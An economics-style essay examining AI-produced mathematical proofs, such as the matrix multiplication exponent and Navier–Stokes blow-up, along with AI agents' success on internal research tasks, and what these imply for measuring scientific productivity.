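The 1990 value of the matrix multiplication exponent comes from a method by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), researchers then lowered the exponent by about 0.005 in 34 years, and an OpenAI model later lowered it by 0.12, more than 20 times as much.

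On 24 November, OpenAI released a second AI-generated proof, which shows that no method can do better than 9/4, or 2.25. The largest possible improvement on the school method was therefore 0.75, and people had already achieved 84% of it. This partly supports the suspicion of depletion that the table would have raised in 2024. But the other 16% remained to be found, so depletion does not explain why progress almost stopped in 1990.

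Maier suggests that methods stalled near 2.37 because the true value is not 2, as many researchers had expected. This explains why nobody reached 2, but not why they got stuck 0.12 above the real limit. More likely, they had got all they could from their existing methods. The AI took another route, using a theory of Strassen's from the 1980s, so at least one of its main ingredients was older than the stall. Three mathematicians, Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam, have since shown that this route has a limit too, and cannot go below 9/4. Because each approach has its own limit, progress in a field can stall even when a different approach could take it further.

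The proof was hard to find, but people could follow it. Within weeks, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof of the faster method, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had explained the method to specialists.

The November proof works by contradiction. If a method had an exponent below 9/4, mathematicians could use it repeatedly to shrink a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would become smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such method can exist. Earlier results had shown only that the work must be at least some constant multiple of n², such as 2.5n², which left an exponent of 2 possible.

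The exponent cannot be lowered again, even by more or abler researchers. Few fields have a known end point like this, so economists usually have to guess whether a slowdown means that a field is nearly finished.

People had also been stuck on the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and for decades most experts agreed. OpenAI reports that one of its models disproved the conjecture. Will Sawin of Princeton then refined the proof, showing that the number can grow at least as fast as n^1.014. In both cases, many experts had expected the wrong answer, which probably discouraged them from looking for the right one, so a shared mistake can waste a field's effort even when plenty remains to discover.

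### Four thousand problems

These are famous problems, and famous successes are weak evidence of how often AI fails. A release by OpenAI on 6 October 2026 is more informative. It contained 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, which the company sorted into 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that each of the 372 results solves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one. If each result corresponds to a different problem, the model succeeded at least partly on about 9% of them.

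OpenAI produced its mathematical results with little effort. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot.

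One explanation is that people had never tried very hard to solve many of these problems. Mathematicians can ask questions faster than they can answer them, so a problem can stay open for years because nobody has spent a month on it. *FrontierMath*, from the research group Epoch AI, raised this possibility about earlier AI solutions to problems posed by Erdős. The group therefore built a test from problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

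Neglect is almost the opposite of depletion, since it means easy discoveries were still available. But it doesn't explain falling research productivity very well. As the number of mathematicians grew, they should have had more time for neglected problems, unless they crowded into the same few topics or the number of open problems grew even faster.

Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* also gives some evidence for the knowledge burden. It describes an AI proof that began where Yuen's own work on a problem in quantum computing had stopped. The proof got further by using techniques that were "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in two areas of mathematics. If so, the people who had the missing knowledge were not working on the problem. An AI model trained on the literature of every field does not depend on those specialists taking it up. Yet Yuen also describes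 a "leap of intuition" in the AI's account of its reasoning, so wide knowledge may not have been enough.

Depletion also persists. The model made no reported progress on about nine in ten problems. Those that remain are presumably harder on average, so the same model would probably solve a smaller share of them if OpenAI ran it again for the same time. Similarly, an earlier model solved ten well-known problems in August, but Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that the team had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each.

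The time per result should also include failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, the 372 results took 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours each. That is still less than a working week, but more than ten times the three hours counted for a successful attempt alone.

Sorting the 4,000 problems could separate these explanations further. If the main obstacle was neglect, the model should have done much better on obscure problems than on ones that many people had attempted. If it was the knowledge burden, the model should have done best on problems whose proofs combine techniques from distant fields. If it was depletion, the model's success rate should have been lowest in the oldest and most heavily studied areas, even among problems that people had tried equally hard to solve.

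### What the Navier–Stokes proof cost

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with the speed becoming infinite at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated proof that such a flow can break down.

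This took far more effort than the October results. About 10,000 agents worked at once, and OpenAI gave groups of them different versions of the problem. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they finished in 88 hours, and producing a version of the proof that a computer could check took another 17. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about three per agent per hour, and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

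To compare this with human research, we would have to express it in researchers. There are several reasonable ways to do so:

| How to count the effort | Calculation | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 10,000 agents × 88 hours, at 8,760 hours a year | 100 |
| Working time | The same hours, at 2,000 hours a year | 440 |
| Tokens | 130 billion, at 500,000 per researcher per day and 250 days a year | 1,040 |
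| Cost | $5 million, at $200,000 per mathematician per year | 25 |

The third row uses the conversion from Chan and colleagues. The $5 million and $200,000 figures are illustrative because OpenAI did not give an exact cost.

The answers differ about 40-fold depending on whether we measure by cost or by tokens. Suppose ten mathematicians had worked full time on the problem for 90 years (900 researcher-years). The AI agents would then have been 36 times as productive as the mathematicians by cost, but slightly less productive by tokens. The comparison also favors the agents, because they started with everything the mathematicians had learned.

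The last row follows Bloom and colleagues' method and is the best of the four for an economist, because it shows what else the money could have bought. But the price of AI work changes quickly. If efficiency keeps doubling about 1.33 times a year, as Tadepalli estimates, a calculation that costs $5 million today will cost about $2 million in a year. Discoveries would then become cheaper in dollars even if each one needed twice as much work. To see whether discoveries were getting harder, economists would have to divide spending by the price of a fixed amount of AI ability, just as they now divide it by wages.

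The $5 million excludes the cost of training the model, and other inputs are also easy to miss. Across all the major problems OpenAI tried in the same effort, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, more than twice as many as on Navier–Stokes alone. OpenAI also began after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Such rumours are useful because they suggest that a solution is within reach. Credit is also disputed, and if the proof drew on other people's unpublished ideas, their work should be counted as an input too.

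The cost of a discovery also varies enormously. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find its ten solutions in August would cost about $2,000, or $200 per solution. The Navier–Stokes proof cost $5 million, which is 25,000 times as much as one of those solutions. An average cost per discovery would therefore depend almost entirely on which problems a company chose to attempt.

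### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Mathematics also differs from most researchers' daily work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how well AI agents handle tasks from the company's own research. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*).

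The agents' weaker skill limits how much time they save. Suppose a project has one task of each kind, and each takes a person three hours. If a person redoes whatever the agents get wrong, the project takes an average of 2.9 hours of human work instead of six, making it about twice as fast. Making the agents perfect at checking training runs would reduce this only to 2.25 hours, while raising their success rate at inference code to 79% would reduce it to about 1.3 hours. These figures exclude the time a person needs to identify the failed tasks.

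The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. If researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the overall rate could stay at 46% even as the agents get much better. If researchers learn to assign only suitable tasks, the rate could rise without any improvement in the agents.

OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. It warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much as these measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. People still choose research priorities and judge which results to pursue. An agent monitoring a training run can catch a fault early, but it cannot shorten a three-month run to a week.

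### Where experiments set the pace

Laboratory scientists have the same problem with living cells, materials and patients. The best evidence comes from Hao and co-authors' study of 41.3 million natural science papers, as described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026). Work that used AI moved towards the areas with the most data. We would expect this if AI speeds up the analysis of measurements much more than the measurements themselves.

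Protein research shows how far analysis can get ahead of drug development. By 2022, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, when working out a single one in a laboratory could take months or years. Drug approvals have shown no upward trend since 2017, but they are not yet a fair test of these predictions. A drug usually takes about a decade to develop, so few that began with the predictions could have reached patients. That delay is also why this large advance in analysis has so far had little effect on the number of new drugs.

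Different AI models may also make the same mistakes. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study by Song and co-authors, who compared leading models from four companies on chemistry and physics and found that the errors of any two models had a correlation above 0.8. A laboratory that asked four models which experiment to run would therefore get answers that were far from independent. If all four answers were based on the same wrong idea, researchers could spend months testing it.

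### More papers and narrower topics

Most scientists use AI as an assistant. Hao and co-authors found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations. But the range of topics scientists studied as a group shrank by 4.6%, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%.

The threefold difference is probably larger than AI's effect on a given scientist, since ambitious and well-funded people may be more likely to adopt AI. Kusumegi and co-authors studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and found that output increased by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. The largest gains were in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from faster writing, which is useful but does not make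 discoveries easier.

More papers mean more reviewing. Suppose 1,000 scientists each write two papers a year, and every paper needs three reviews. Each scientist must then do six reviews a year. If AI helps them write three papers each, they must do nine. At five hours per review, each scientist spends another 15 hours a year reviewing, and journals have no more space for the best work than before.

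Reviews may also need more care. Kusumegi and co-authors found that complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among AI-assisted manuscripts it now tends to go with weaker content. Castellacci and colleagues report an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one made-up reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. AI has made reviewing a greater source of institutional drag, because reviewers who once trusted polished prose and a plausible reference list now have to check both.

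Castellacci and colleagues argue that novelty and disruption have not risen along with output. They may be right, but the studies they cite for this are too old to show it. The main one, by Park, Leahey and Funk, uses data ending in 2010, long before these AI tools existed. Whether AI has made the average paper more or less original is still an open question.

### Why the old counts lose their meaning

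Papers per scientist was never a good measure of discovery, but it was roughly comparable from year to year as long as a paper took a similar amount of work. If AI raises the number of papers by half while the number of important discoveries stays the same, papers per scientist will rise by half and discoveries per paper will fall by a third. Neither figure is informative about research productivity, because only the effort of writing a paper changed.

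Other publication measures have the same weakness. Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025), in *Opinion paper. Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, expect AI to affect the authors, words and references that their field analyzes. They ask whether papers written before and after AI came into use can still be compared. For example, if many scientists let the same few models suggest their references, CD scores could change even if the research did not. Changes in the wording of titles would be equally hard to interpret.

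Counting researchers is no easier when AI agents do some of the work. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures how long agents run, not what they discover. If an economist still counted an agent workday the same as a human one, a team of 100 people would count as 410 researchers. If the team then made progress twice as fast, its measured research productivity would fall by about half, even though each person was achieving twice as much.

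Leaving the agents out has the opposite fault. All the progress would count as the work of 100 people, and a company could appear to have made its staff more productive by buying more computers. Spending is a better measure than either count, but it varies widely from person to person. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users of agents at OpenAI run up bills of up to $23,000 a day, which would pay for about 29 skilled workers at $800 a day each.

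### Mathematics is cheap to check

The most impressive results so far come from mathematics, where success is unusually easy to recognise. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and checking the Navier–Stokes proof took only 17 hours, including the time to translate it into a form the computer could read. Epoch AI likewise includes only problems whose proposed solutions a program can verify.

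Frequent failure is practical when results are cheap to check. OpenAI's model produced 372 results from about 4,000 attempts, and the company could discard the failures at little cost. If the same model proposed 4,000 drugs and 372 worked, someone would still have to test all 4,000. At $10 million per trial, that would cost $40 billion, and patients would bear the risks of more than 3,600 useless treatments. The success rate would be the same, but research productivity would be far lower.

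It also makes training easier, because a developer can reward a model automatically for every correct proof. Developers have no similarly quick way to reward a model for choosing a good experiment or recognising that researchers across a whole field are asking the wrong question. AI may therefore be better at mathematics than at most other research for reasons unrelated to how many discoveries are left.

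People had also stated nearly all of these problems precisely before AI tried to solve them. In biology or economics, finding a question that an experiment can answer is often a large part of the work. A fairer test would give AI and human teams the same budget in a laboratory science, let each choose its own questions, and wait to see which results other scientists could reproduce.
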